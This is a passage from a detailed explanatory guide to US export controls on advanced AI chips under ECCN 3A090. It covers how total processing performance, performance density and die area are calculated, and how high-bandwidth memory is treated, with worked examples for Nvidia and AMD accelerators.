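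One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out (Topic 24) that BIS had not defined "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The choice of definition could double a chip's score. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2,400 if each counts as one operation and 4,800 if each counts as two.

Another commenter (Topic 20) asked whether BIS meant to include any kind of data processing, because a technical note mentioned "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations". Network switches process a lot of data but are not much use for AI. A third commenter (Topic 23) asked for a formula.

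Topic 22 concerned programmable chips, which the customer configures after buying them. Such a chip has no fixed calculating ability when it leaves the factory, so it is unclear how to measure its speed. The commenter suggested writing a practical manual or borrowing the measures that other entries on the control list use for these chips. BIS considered writing a guide with one of its technical advisory committees but decided to simplify the entry instead.

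The new wording deals well with most of this by counting only multiply-accumulates, counting each as two operations, and giving a formula. It helps less with programmable chips, which are still on the list of ICs that 3A090 covers and whose theoretical peak still depends on how they are configured. The exporter will probably rely on the maker's highest advertised speed.

### From one die to eight

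TPP is "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit". BIS spells this out as a sum,

TPP = TPP₁ + TPP₂ + … + TPPₙ,

where *n* is the number of processing units. The sum runs over the whole IC, so it makes no difference whether the units share a die. Three accelerators show the effect. The speeds are the makers' own, for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second.

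| Package | Compute dies | Speed | TPP of the package | TPP per compute die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM version) | 1 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 18,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 1,307 | about 20,900 | about 2,600 |

The MI300X is the predecessor of the MI325X. It has the same arithmetic circuits and less memory, so its TPP is the same.

AMD publishes enough detail to reproduce its figure from the individual dies. Each compute die has 38 working compute units. Each unit can do 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 2.1 billion cycles per second, so each die can do up to 81.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Multiplying by 2 and by 16 gives a TPP of about 2,615 per die, or 20,919 for all eight. The four I/O dies underneath add nothing, because AMD advertises no multiply-accumulates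 for them.

All three packages are far above the 4,800 threshold. An H100 die or half a B200 would exceed it alone, but it would take two MI300X compute dies to do so. Whether a single MI300X compute die is controlled depends on its performance density, and therefore on its area.

BIS does not define "processing unit" in these notes. For a package of identical parts, this does not affect the total, since adding up 304 compute units gives the same result as adding up eight dies. It could matter inside a compute unit, because AMD's compute units contain both specialised circuits for matrices and more general circuits. Across the whole package, the general circuits can do about 163 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. If they counted as separate processing units, they would add about 5,200 to the MI325X's processing performance, bringing it to about 26,100. But BIS treats the MI325X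 as below its 21,000 limit for easier licence review, so it evidently takes one figure for the compute unit as a whole and does not add every circuit that can multiply.

### When the dies are not alike

The sum becomes harder when a package combines dies that are good at different things. Suppose die A does its best work on 8-bit numbers and die B on 16-bit numbers, with these TPPs:

| | At 8 bits | At 16 bits | Best value |
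|---|---|---|---|
| Die A | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Die B | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 4,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The exporter could add up the dies' values at each bit length and take the higher total, which gives 4,500. Or the exporter could take each die's highest value and add those, which gives 6,000. The threshold of 4,800 lies between the two results.

The 4,500 figure has reasonable support. BIS tells exporters to use the highest TPP when "the IC" is designed for several bit lengths, and an IC here means the whole package. That seems to mean calculating one total for the package at each bit length, then choosing the highest. CSET describes the calculation in the same order, with the chip's performance worked out at every possible bit length before the highest value is picked. A brochure for this package would probably also list one speed for 8-bit arithmetic and another for 16-bit.

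However, 6,000 fits the text better. Under BIS's published formula, the exporter adds the TPPs of the individual processing units, and each TPP already includes a bit length. The exporter gets 4,500 only by adding a condition that BIS does not impose, that the bit lengths must match. The hardware can also reach 6,000, because the two dies can run at the same time, one on 8-bit numbers and the other on 16-bit numbers. If the notes call for the theoretical maximum, that combination ought to qualify.

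CSET's description is only weak evidence against this, since it was explaining ordinary chips and not this problem. The phrase "the IC" is a stronger objection, and it leaves the question open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) also covers the chip rule, but its technical answers are all about die area and do not settle the question.

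A designer using two dies could gain at most a factor of two from the lower reading. In the extreme case, one die has a TPP of 4,700 at 8 bits and can't do 16-bit arithmetic, while the other has a TPP of 4,700 at 16 bits and can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Their combined TPP is 4,700 at either bit length, but the sum of their best values is 9,400. The gap could be wider with more dies and more bit lengths.

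The choice of reading matters less for datacentre chips than for gaming products, because datacentre chips also face a density test. A datacentre package with a TPP of 4,500 is still in 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more, which means it has no more than about 760 square millimetres of the silicon that counts. With a larger area, it would normally fall into 3A090.b. For a gaming product, a TPP of 4,800 is the only threshold, so the package is outside 3A090 altogether under one reading and in 3A090.a under the other.

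This problem is mostly hypothetical for now. The compute dies in a B200 or an MI300X are copies of each other, so both methods give the same answer. AMD's MI300A mixes different kinds of cores, but its six compute dies have a combined TPP of about 15,700 and its ordinary processor cores add less than 100, whichever bit length the exporter chooses. A company that did build a chip like the one in the example could support its TPP calculation in a letter of explanation, which BIS encourages licence applicants to do, according to the copy of the EAR that CustomsMobile published in August 2026.

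### Circuits that are switched off

Almost no large AI chip is sold with all of its circuitry working, which raises the question of whether the disabled parts count toward its processing performance. The H100's die, for example, has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia enables 132 of them in the version above and 114 in a version for standard expansion slots.

The disabled compute units are literally "on the integrated circuit", and the technical notes have no exception for them, but BIS can't be counting them. BIS says the MI325X meets the TPP limit of 21,000. With all 40 compute units on each die enabled, at the same clock speed, its TPP would be about 22,000. The total comes to 20,900 only without the two units per die that AMD disables.

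Nvidia's H20, an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, also suggests that disabled capacity does not count. When BIS eventually required a licence for the chip, it did not argue that this capacity should have been counted from the start.

When chipmakers permanently disable circuits, they often do so during testing by breaking fuses, which are tiny links on the die. After that, the extra speed those circuits would have provided is no longer theoretically possible in any useful sense.

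A limit in firmware, the software that controls the chip's basic operation, is different because the circuits still work and new firmware could release them. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally removed the limit a few weeks later by releasing a test driver. An exporter who relied on such a limit to keep TPP under 4,800 would have trouble arguing that the limited figure was the "maximum value theoretically possible". The same applies to a firmware limit on clock speed, because TPP rises in proportion to clock speed.

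In the technical notes, BIS doesn't distinguish between limits set by fuses and limits set by firmware. The sensible test is probably whether a buyer could realistically restore the speed. This test would exclude circuits disabled by blown fuses and count those disabled by a setting the customer can change. A lock that only the manufacturer can open, with a secret cryptographic key, is an intermediate case, because the buyer may never get the extra speed but the manufacturer could supply it later without shipping any hardware.

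### Why a bare die can measure higher

The timing of these cuts also matters. CSET points out that a chip's TPP can rise or fall between the foundry and the finished package.

Each die in a package with several dies has a lower TPP than the whole package, as the MI300X shows. When a package has only one die, the bare die may have a higher TPP than the finished chip, because the manufacturer often reduces a chip's performance during testing and packaging. An H100 die, for example, has 144 blocks before Nvidia disables any. If they all worked at the finished chip's clock speed, the die's TPP would be about 17,300, compared with 15,800 after packaging. For an H20, TPP could drop from 17,300 to 2,368.

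These figures are less certain for bare dies than for finished chips. Before testing, nobody knows which blocks on a particular die are defective. The manufacturer may not have chosen the final clock speed yet, and an unfinished die has no brochure. "Theoretically possible" could mean the speed of a perfect die of that design or the speed that testing shows a particular die can reach. The first meaning is easier to apply because the designer knows that speed in advance, but it overstates what most dies can do.

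Both effects can occur in one product. An MI300X compute die with all 40 units working would have a TPP of about 2,750, so eight of them would total about 22,000 before packaging and 20,900 afterward. A buyer who obtained the dies before some units were disabled might get more performance than the official product offers, if the buyer could package them.

### Fast links and slow links

TPP has no term for the speed of the connections between dies. Two dies with a TPP of 3,000 each make a package with a TPP of 6,000, whether they exchange data through thousands of fine wires or over a much slower link.

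A B200 would have a TPP of 36,000 whatever the speed of the link between its two dies, but a slow link can make the chip much slower in use. Suppose the chip multiplies two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 16-bit numbers, and one die then has to send the result to the other. The multiplication takes about half a millisecond at peak speed. The result is 134 megabytes, and Nvidia's link of 10 terabytes per second transfers it in less than 0.03 milliseconds, even if only half of that speed is available in each direction. A link of 100 gigabytes per second would take 1.3 milliseconds, so the receiving die could wait more than twice as long as the multiplication took.

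Adding up the dies' performance without regard to the links between them makes the count simple and hard to game, since a designer can't bring a package under the threshold by slowing its internal links. But it also gives a package with poor links the same score as one with good links, even though poor links can slow the chip in practice. Software can only partly compensate by arranging the work so that the dies exchange less data.

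BIS dropped the 2022 link-speed criterion from 3A090, but the document containing the revised entry contradicts itself on this point. When a commenter asked how to calculate the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" (Topic 21), BIS replied that it was keeping this parameter in the revised 3A090. The revised entry contains no such parameter, and CSET lists its removal among the notable changes. The phrase remains only in 3A991.p, an entry for less sensitive ICs, with a threshold of 150 gigabytes per second. Perhaps the answer was left over from an earlier draft. The text of the entry binds exporters, and under that text a slow link doesn't reduce the TPP.

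## Step three: measuring die area and performance density

Performance density (PD) is TPP divided by what 3A090 calls the applicable die area. This area is measured in square millimetres and, in the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security printed in February 2025, "includes all die area of logic dies" made on a process with non-planar transistors. Morrison Foerster's list of the November 2026 changes does not mention the definition. The measurement matters only for datacentre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800, where it can determine which of the two tiers a chip falls into or whether the chip is controlled at all.

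### Which silicon counts

The exporter needs to know whether each piece of silicon is a logic die and what kind of transistor its process makes. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon. Flat channels leak too much current when they are very short, so manufacturers raised the channel into a thin fin with the gate on three sides (a FinFET). In the newest processes, the gate surrounds the channel (gate-all-around). FinFET and gate-all-around transistors are both non-planar.

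Whether a process is non-planar depends on the shape of its transistors, and the nanometre figure is mostly a marketing name. CSET gives 16 nm or below as the typical range for non-planar processes, which is a good rule of thumb, but Intel has made FinFETs, which are non-planar, on a 22 nm process since 2012. A logic die from that process would count, while one from GlobalFoundries's planar 22 nm process would not.

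| Piece of silicon | Does its area count? |
|---|---|
| Compute die | Yes, if non-planar |
| Input/output (I/O) die | Yes, if non-planar |
| Active base die (a logic die under other dies) | Yes, if non-planar |
| Separate cache die | Probably, if non-planar |
| Planar logic die | No |
| Passive interposer (wiring but no transistors) | No |
| Blank silicon for mechanical support | No |
| Memory stack | No (step four) |

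All twelve logic dies in AMD's MI300X count toward its die area, because AMD (2024) lists both of its processes, 5 nm and 6 nm, as FinFET. According to *AMD MI300* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023), each I/O die includes 64 megabytes of cache and three video decoders. These add nothing to the chip's TPP, but the definition includes logic dies whether or not they do the arithmetic that TPP measures. AMD's newer MI350 follows the same pattern, with eight 3 nm compute dies on two 6 nm FinFET base dies, according to the technology site Wccftech.

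Whether to count cache was open to dispute, because cache can take up a large part of a processor but stores data without doing arithmetic. Assistant Secretary of Commerce Thea Rozman Kendler addressed the question in a briefing on November 6, 2023, three weeks after BIS released the rule. According to a CSET footnote, she clarified that exporters count the entire area of a non-planar logic die, including caches, but not separate memory stacks. An oral briefing carries less authority than the regulation, but this one is consistent with the regulation's phrase "all die area".

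The clarification also makes the measurement much easier, because the exporter needs only the outline of each die. If only the logic counted, the exporter would need a map of the circuits on every chip and would have to justify where each boundary runs. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, a commercial teardown, provides such a map for one chip, dividing each die into logic, memory, I/O and analog circuits.

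Die area includes idle circuits, so Nvidia's H20 has a performance density (PD) of only 2.9, compared with about 19.4 for an H100, which uses the same die.

A separate die that holds only cache, like those AMD bonds to some of its Ryzen processors, is harder to classify, but its area probably counts. It is neither part of a larger logic die nor the kind of memory stack that Kendler mentioned, and one could argue that it is a memory die because it only stores data. However, manufacturers make this cache from ordinary logic transistors on an ordinary logic process, and the same circuits would certainly count if the designer had left them on the processor die. It would be odd if moving them to a separate die raised the chip's performance density.

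AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming product, shows how much could depend on which dies count. Its processor has one compute die of about 304 square millimetres and six small dies of about 37.5 each, which hold cache and memory controllers. All seven are FinFET dies. The TPP is about 1,965, so the PD is 3.7 with the small dies and 6.5 without them. If AMD sold the chip for datacentres, it would fall in 3A090.b with a PD of 3.7 and in 3A090.a with a PD of 6.5. The small dies are easier to call logic because they hold memory controllers, so 3.7 is very likely right.

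### What happens to planar dies

TPP includes every processing unit on the IC, whether or not its transistors are planar, but the area includes only non-planar dies. A planar die can therefore add to a package's performance but not to its counted area.

If every die is planar, the applicable area is zero and the formula divides by zero. The sensible reading is that such a chip has no PD and so can't meet a minimum PD. Only the TPP threshold of 4,800 would then apply. Such a chip isn't far from practical hardware. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28 nm planar chip from 2015, had a TPP of about 740 on a die of at most 331 square millimetres. With the same performance per unit of area, a die at the lithography limit of 858 square millimetres would reach about 1,900. A package with two of those dies would have a TPP of about 3,800, and on this reading neither paragraph would control it.

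Suppose the designer of a planar chip with a TPP of 2,000 adds a FinFET I/O die of 100 square millimetres. The applicable area rises from zero to 100, the PD is 20, and the package falls in 3A090.a, although its arithmetic is no faster than before. BIS presumably had no such chip in mind, but *From Gate All Around to Complementary FETs*, an article by the chip-design software maker Synopsys, describes multi-die products that increasingly combine planar, FinFET and gate-all-around transistors.

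### Dies on top of one another

When one logic die sits on another, the exporter could add their areas or measure only the footprint of the stack. The wording favours adding the areas, because the definition includes "all die area of logic dies" and a covered die still has area.

Paragraph 3A090.c of the same entry, which covers high-bandwidth memory, supports this. It uses a different density, bandwidth divided by "the area of the package or stack". This measures footprint, since a stack of twelve memory dies covers no more area than one die. BIS evidently knows how to write a footprint test, but it used different wording for logic. The contrast would be stronger if BIS had drafted both definitions together, but it added the memory paragraph in December 2024, more than a year after it defined PD.

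Adding the areas also suits the purpose of the test. Suppose a manufacturer splits the imaginary chip, with a TPP of 6,000 and 800 square millimetres of logic, into two halves and stacks them. Adding the areas gives a PD of 7.5, the same as if the halves were side by side. Counting only the footprint doubles the PD to 15. A footprint rule would therefore give two packages with the same TPP and logic area different scores because of how the manufacturer arranged the halves.

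PD doesn't account for the connections between dies in other cases, and its definition gives an exporter no basis for doing so when dies are stacked. Stacking shortens those connections and so makes the package more useful than the same dies spread out, but that doesn't justify measuring area by the footprint.

The rule's wording is less clear about a single die that has two layers of transistors, one built over the other. The definition of applicable area mentions only dies, although the glossary's definition of a three-dimensional IC also mentions active layers. The area of a two-layer die would therefore probably count once, giving it a higher PD than the same circuits on two bonded dies. The complementary transistors in the title of the Synopsys article, which stack two transistors of opposite types, are a way of fitting more into one die, so the area to count is clearly that die's area.

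### The MI300X worked through

The MI300X has a TPP of about 20,919. Patel and colleagues put each compute die at about 115 square millimetres and each I/O die at about 370, which gives

8 × 115 + 4 × 370 = 920 + 1,480 = 2,400 square millimetres,

and a PD of 20,919 ÷ 2,400, or about 8.7. The alternatives are far apart:

| Silicon included | Area (mm²) | PD |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve logic dies | 2,400 | 8.7 |
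| Footprint of the stacked logic | 1,480 | 14.1 |
| Compute dies only | 920 | 22.7 |

The footprint equals the area of the I/O dies because the compute dies lie entirely within their outlines. The interposer underneath has no transistors, so its area doesn't count. It would otherwise add about 3,000 square millimetres, since Patel and colleagues give its size as 3.5 times the lithography limit. They also mention more than a dozen pieces of support silicon in the package, and any blank ones don't count either.

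None of this changes the result for the MI300X, because its TPP alone puts it in 3A090.a, whatever its die area.

Counting the I/O die could change the classification of a smaller package made from the same dies. Suppose AMD sold a package of one compute die on one I/O die for datacentres, which it does not. The TPP would be about 2,615 and the area 485 square millimetres, for a PD of 5.4. That is below 5.92, so the package would fall in 3A090.b. If the I/O die did not count, the PD would be 22.7 and the package would fall in 3A090.a. With two compute dies on the I/O die, as in the actual product, the TPP rises to about 5,230, which is enough to put the package in 3A090.a whatever its density.

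The area of ordinary processor cores also counts. The MI300A has three dies of these cores, each about 70 square millimetres, which bring the package's total area to about 2,380 square millimetres and its PD to 6.6. Without them, the PD would be 7.2.

### Where the area decides

A hypothetical datacentre package has one FinFET die of 400 square millimetres and a TPP of 4,000. Its PD is 10, so it falls in 3A090.a. The designer then adds a second die that does no arithmetic.

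| Second die | Applicable area (mm²) | PD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 | 3A090.a |
| Planar, 400 mm² | 400 | 10 | 3A090.a |
| Non-planar, 400 mm² | 800 | 5 | 3A090.b |

Adding a non-planar die of 276 square millimetres would be enough to reach 3A090.b, because 4,000 ÷ 5.92 is just under 676. To leave control altogether, the package would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of non-planar logic, because 3A090.b applies at this TPP down to a PD of 1.6, and 4,000 ÷ 1.6 is 2,500. That is over six times its original area and slightly more than an MI300X has.

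Even moving a datacentre chip from 3A090.a to 3A090.b helps an exporter, who can use the Notified Advanced Computing exception for a datacentre chip in .b but not for one in .a. As CSET described the exception in 2023, the exporter had to apply at least 25 days before shipping to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and needed no licence for the other destinations. The advantage for sales to China shrank in January 2026, when BIS eased its licence review for some chips in .a.

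The same arithmetic works for any TPP. The exporter divides the TPP by 5.92 to find the die area at which 3A090.a stops applying, and by 1.6 or 3.2 to find the area at which 3A090.b stops applying.

| TPP | Area needed to leave .a (mm²) | Area needed to leave .b (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 338 | 625 |
| 2,399 | 405 | 750 |
| 2,400 | 405 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 507 | 1,875 |
| 4,799 | 811 | 2,999 |

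The die area a chip needs to escape control doubles when its TPP rises from 2,399 to 2,400, because the lower limit on performance density falls from 3.2 to 1.6.

### What fits in one exposure

That jump has a consequence for ordinary chips. If a single die within the lithography limit of 858 square millimetres has a TPP of 2,400 or more, its PD is at least

2,400 ÷ 858 ≈ 2.8.

A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to bring its performance density below 1.6. A single exposure can't print a die that large, so a one-die datacentre chip with that TPP always falls under at least 3A090.b. For one-die chips, 2,400 is therefore simply a ceiling on TPP. The 1.6 boundary can matter only for packages with several logic dies and for wafer-scale chips, which run across many exposures.

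Turning the table around shows the highest TPP that a datacentre chip of a given size can have without falling under either paragraph:

| Applicable area (mm²) | Highest TPP outside control | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Just under 1,600 | The TPP floor |
| 500 to 750 | Just under 3.2 × area | PD of 3.2 |
| 750 to 1,500 | Just under 2,400 | TPP of 2,400 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | Just under 1.6 × area | PD of 1.6 |
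| Above 3,000 | Just under 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 |

Nvidia's three chips for China fall in the first three rows, one in each. Nvidia used the same strategy for all three, keeping each chip's TPP slightly below the limit for its die area. That limit is 1,600 for the L2 (about 295 square millimetres), about 1,950 for the L20 (609 square millimetres) and 2,400 for the H20 (814 square millimetres).

Measurement precision starts to matter with the L20. At its TPP of about 1,910, its PD would reach 3.2 if its area were 597 square millimetres, about 2% less than its actual size. Sawing always leaves a narrow border around the circuit, and a border a tenth of a millimetre wide would add about 10 square millimetres to a die this large. The definition does not say where a die's edge is, though "all die area" suggests the whole physical piece. Outsiders have the bigger problem of finding a die area at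 all, and CSET could not find one for some of the more than 100 chips it examined.

High-NA lithography would tighten the limits for single dies. It limits die area to 429 square millimetres, which puts every such die in the first row of the table, where the TPP ceiling is 1,600. Any such die with a TPP of about 2,540 or more would be dense enough for 3A090.a.

Few products have a PD near the 1.6 boundary. Cerebras makes a wafer-scale processor of 46,225 square millimetres, but its TPP is so far above 4,800 that the area is irrelevant. Joining ordinary compute dies doesn't lower the PD either. AMD's older MI210 has one die of about 724 square millimetres and a TPP of about 2,900. This gives it a PD of 4 and puts it in 3A090.b. The MI250 has two such dies and the same PD, but its TPP of about 5,800 puts it in 3A090.a.

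Adding dies can bring a package's PD below 1.6 only if the extra dies are slow. Four H100 dies, each cut to a TPP of 1,199, would have a total TPP of 4,796 on 3,256 square millimetres. The PD would be about 1.5, and the package would fall outside both paragraphs with twice the TPP of an H20. But each die would run at less than a tenth of its normal speed, and the designer would need four of the largest dies that anyone makes to get less than a third of the performance of one H100.

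### Silicon added for its area

A cheaper approach would be to add dies that do very little. The definition requires a logic die made on a non-planar process, but neither it nor the clarification that CSET records sets a minimum amount of function. A blank piece of silicon would not qualify because it has no circuits, but a FinFET die with a few working circuits and many idle ones would be hard to exclude under the wording, especially since the idle circuits on an H20 count.

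The best argument against counting a die that only adds area is that it isn't a "logic die" in any ordinary sense. The EAR also prohibit actions taken with intent to evade them, and a purchase order for useless silicon would be evidence of that intent. But designing a product to fit under a threshold is not in itself evasion. CSET says Nvidia acted legally when it developed chips below the 2022 thresholds, and BIS responded by changing the thresholds.

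The extra silicon would not cost much. The earlier package with a TPP of 4,000 needs more than 2,100 square millimetres of additional logic to fall outside the controls, which six dies of 400 square millimetres would provide. A 300 mm wafer holds about 140 dies of that size. At an illustrative $4,000 for a wafer on an old FinFET process, each die costs about $28 and all six about $170, while datacentre accelerators sell for thousands of dollars. Defects would hardly matter either, because the added dies would have almost no function to disrupt.

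An old process is the natural choice for padding because the designer needs area rather than transistors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that TSMC's 3 nm N3E process is about 56% denser than the previous generation and costs about 35% more, but padding gains nothing from the extra density.

Shrinking a die is a disadvantage for a designer close to a density limit. If Nvidia moved the L20's circuits to N3E and the whole die shrank in proportion, its area would fall from 609 to about 390 square millimetres. Its performance density would rise from 3.1 to 4.9, and the chip would enter 3A090.b with no gain in speed. The shrink would be smaller in practice, because N3E's memory cells are the same size as those of the 5 nm generation. The designer might still have a reason to keep some of the saved area as padding.

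Packaging is the greater expense. The original die and the six extra ones cover 2,800 square millimetres, which would nearly fill an interposer the size of the MI300X's and leave almost no room for memory. Stacking the dies would save space, and their areas would still be added together. But each layer requires another bonding step that can ruin a good compute die, and silicon placed above a compute die impedes its cooling. The support pieces in the MI300X suggest a more modest option. A manufacturer that already needs silicon to hold a package flat could use dies with simple FinFET circuits instead of blank ones.

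A designer may be able to lower performance density by adding useful silicon, such as cache. Cache adds nothing to TPP, but it makes many programs faster because the processor waits less often for data from memory. The MI300X's I/O dies provide 256 megabytes of cache, about five times as much as an H100 has, and they reduce the package's density from 22.7 to 8.7. Adding a large cache die could likewise move a chip with a TPP of 4,000 from 3A090.a to 3A090.b and make it a better accelerator. BIS would have difficulty treating that die as padding after one of its senior officials said that caches count.

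## Step four: treating the stacked memory

Most of the silicon in an MI325X, by area, is memory. None of it affects TPP, and exporters leave it out of the applicable die area. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately under 3A090.c, which applies to stacks shipped by themselves. That paragraph normally stops applying once a packaging company mounts the stacks beside a processor.

### Stacks shipped by themselves

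Before December 2024, US rules kept HBM from some Chinese buyers and uses but not from China as a whole. Chinese firms could still buy it in massive volumes, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, by the think tank CSIS. HBM is convenient to restrict because it is made separately from the processor and very few companies make it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of production, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026).

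The new control came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS reasoned that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM, and that a fast processor is wasted if its memory can't keep up. The test is a new quantity:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres.

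High-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls under 3A090.c if its bandwidth divided by its area is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. For a bare stack, the exporter uses the area of the stack. For a stack inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the package.

Take a fast stack of HBM3E, the generation used in the H200 and the MI325X. It has 1,024 data lines, each carrying about 9.2 gigabits per second. Dividing by 8 to turn bits into bytes gives

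1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,180 gigabytes per second.

The stack measures about 11 by 11 mm, or 121 square millimetres, so its density is about 9.7, nearly five times the limit. Typical figures for other kinds of memory show where the limit lies:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 chip (graphics memory) | 64 | 168 | 0.4 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 |
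| HBM3E stack | 1,180 | 121 | 9.7 |

BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold of 2. The newer HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3E and exceeds the threshold by more. A manufacturer can't avoid the controls by departing from the industry's HBM standard, because BIS counts any dynamic random-access memory (DRAM, ordinary computer memory) above the threshold.

BIS chose bandwidth density over plain bandwidth so that buyers could not switch to a larger number of smaller stacks. The processor test uses performance density for the same reason, but it also sets a minimum performance, while 3A090.c sets no minimum bandwidth. Cutting a processor into small enough pieces therefore takes it out of 3A090.a and .b, but an HBM stack cut into quarters would still be controlled because its density would be 9.7.

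The test's weak point is package area, because the technical note does not cap how much of it counts. If a company put one HBM3E stack alone in a package of 590 square millimetres, about 24 mm on a side, its density would fall to 2 and the literal test would not cover it, even though the stack would be as fast as before. The exporter would, however, struggle to justify the unused space.

The licence requirement for 3A090.c, as BIS adopted it, covers deliveries to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. It also covers deliveries elsewhere to companies headquartered in those places. BIS presumes denial for most applications, but presumes approval when neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

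License Exception HBM covers stacks with a density below 3.3, which in the table means only HBM2. It lets suppliers from the United States and certain allied countries send these stacks to packaging plants, even in China, if the chip's designer buys them directly from the supplier. The finished package must normally stay below the 3A090.a and .b thresholds. A packaging plant with US or allied owners confirms in writing what it did with the stacks. Any other plant must return the finished packages to the supplier, who counts the stacks in them. If the gap between the stacks sent and the stacks returned is over 1%, the supplier must stop shipments to that designer or plant until it finds an explanation, and must report to BIS if it can't. For example, a supplier that sends 10,000 stacks and gets back packages containing 9,890 has a gap of 1.1%.

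BIS announced the control on December 2, 2024, but exporters did not have to comply until December 31. Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung stacks that month, adding to the 6 million that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled, according to Grunewald and Akula. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

### Stacks mounted beside a processor

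Under the co-packaging clause, 3A090.c does not cover an IC that combines HBM with logic if the IC's "dominant function" is processing. The exporter classifies such a package under 3A090.a or .b. The memory adds nothing to TPP because it performs no multiply-accumulates. In its December 2023 answers to exporters' questions, the Bureau of Industry and Security also said to exclude all HBM from the area because HBM is memory, not logic.

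The same stack can therefore need a licence when sold alone but not when sold attached to a processor. Nvidia's H20 has HBM3 with a total bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the original H100. When 3A090.c took effect, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy those stacks alone, which BIS would presumably refuse, but it could buy them attached to an H20 without one.

BIS said it was concerned about HBM exported as a stand-alone product, and that the controls on whatever product contained the memory were sufficient. That is true if the package is itself controlled, but the H20 was below every threshold at the time, so no such control applied to it. BIS closed that gap four months later with its demand to Nvidia, which was based partly on memory bandwidth.

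### Packages built to carry memory out

If HBM can be exported attached to a processor, even a poor processor is enough to get the memory across the border. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processor chips so that a buyer in China could remove the memory. Grunewald and Akula describe the scheme as a loophole in the control, but add that SemiAnalysis considers it contained because the revenues of the firms involved have returned to normal.

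BIS did not discuss packages of this kind when it explained the 2024 rule, but the words "dominant function" look designed for them. A package with a nominal processor and several stacks of fast memory is mainly a memory product, so the exclusion would not apply to it. On that view, the Taiwanese companies were disguising memory products, and the legal gap was narrower than it looked.

BIS gives exporters and customs officers no test for recognising the dominant function. Cost would be a poor test because HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, according to Grunewald and Akula, so a genuine accelerator would be a borderline case. Area would be worse, because memory dies outnumber logic dies in most of these packages. The most workable test is probably whether anyone would buy the package for its processor if the memory could not be removed.

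The density also depends on which package's area is used. Suppose a decoy package measures 40 by 40 mm and holds two HBM3E stacks. If "the area of the package" means all 1,600 square millimetres, the density is 2,360 ÷ 1,600, or about 1.5, and 3A090.c doesn't apply whatever the dominant function is. But this reading would make the co-packaging clause largely unnecessary. The MI325X, for example, has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, and its package is larger than its interposer, which is roughly 3,000 square millimetres, so its density would fall below 2 without any exclusion. BIS more likely meant the package of the memory device itself, which keeps the density of the decoy's stacks at 9.7.

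Grunewald and Akula want BIS to warn chipmakers and packaging companies about orders for HBM packaged so that it is easy to remove. Such warnings would help with the decoys, since a packaging engineer can spot a weak attachment much more easily than a lawyer can determine a package's dominant function.

### Whether the base die is logic

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains that the base die at the bottom of an HBM stack routes signals in and out. The base die stores no data. Through HBM3E, memory companies generally made it on their own planar processes, so its area would not have affected performance density in any case.

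With HBM4, the base dies carry logic circuits and have non-planar transistors. TSMC makes SK Hynix's HBM4 base die on a 12 nm-class FinFET process, and Samsung uses its own 4 nm FinFET process. On its face, the definition of applicable die area covers these dies, since it has no exception for dies under memory. The I/O dies of an MI325X also count, even though they, like the base dies, do no arithmetic.

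BIS's 2023 answer suggests instead that the base die's area should be excluded. Asked whether to count every level of a chip with a vertical structure, BIS said to count all levels when logic is stacked on logic, which confirms the reading in step three. For HBM, it said to exclude "all this area", and the base die is one of the levels. However, BIS did not mention base dies, and in 2023 it had little reason to think about them.

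The wording of 3A090.c gives some support to both sides. BIS says that HBM includes memory permanently attached to "a logic integrated circuit designed as a control interface", provided that this circuit contains the physical layer (the circuits that send and receive the signals). So BIS treats the base die as part of the memory product but also calls it logic.

If each base die has an area of 120 square millimetres (an illustrative figure, close to the footprint of current stacks), eight of them add 960 square millimetres to the denominator.

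| Package with eight HBM4 stacks | PD without base dies | PD with base dies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI325X logic, TPP of 20,919 on 2,400 mm² | 8.7 | 6.2 | 3A090.a either way |
| TPP of 4,000 on 400 mm² | 10 | 2.9 | 3A090.a becomes .b |
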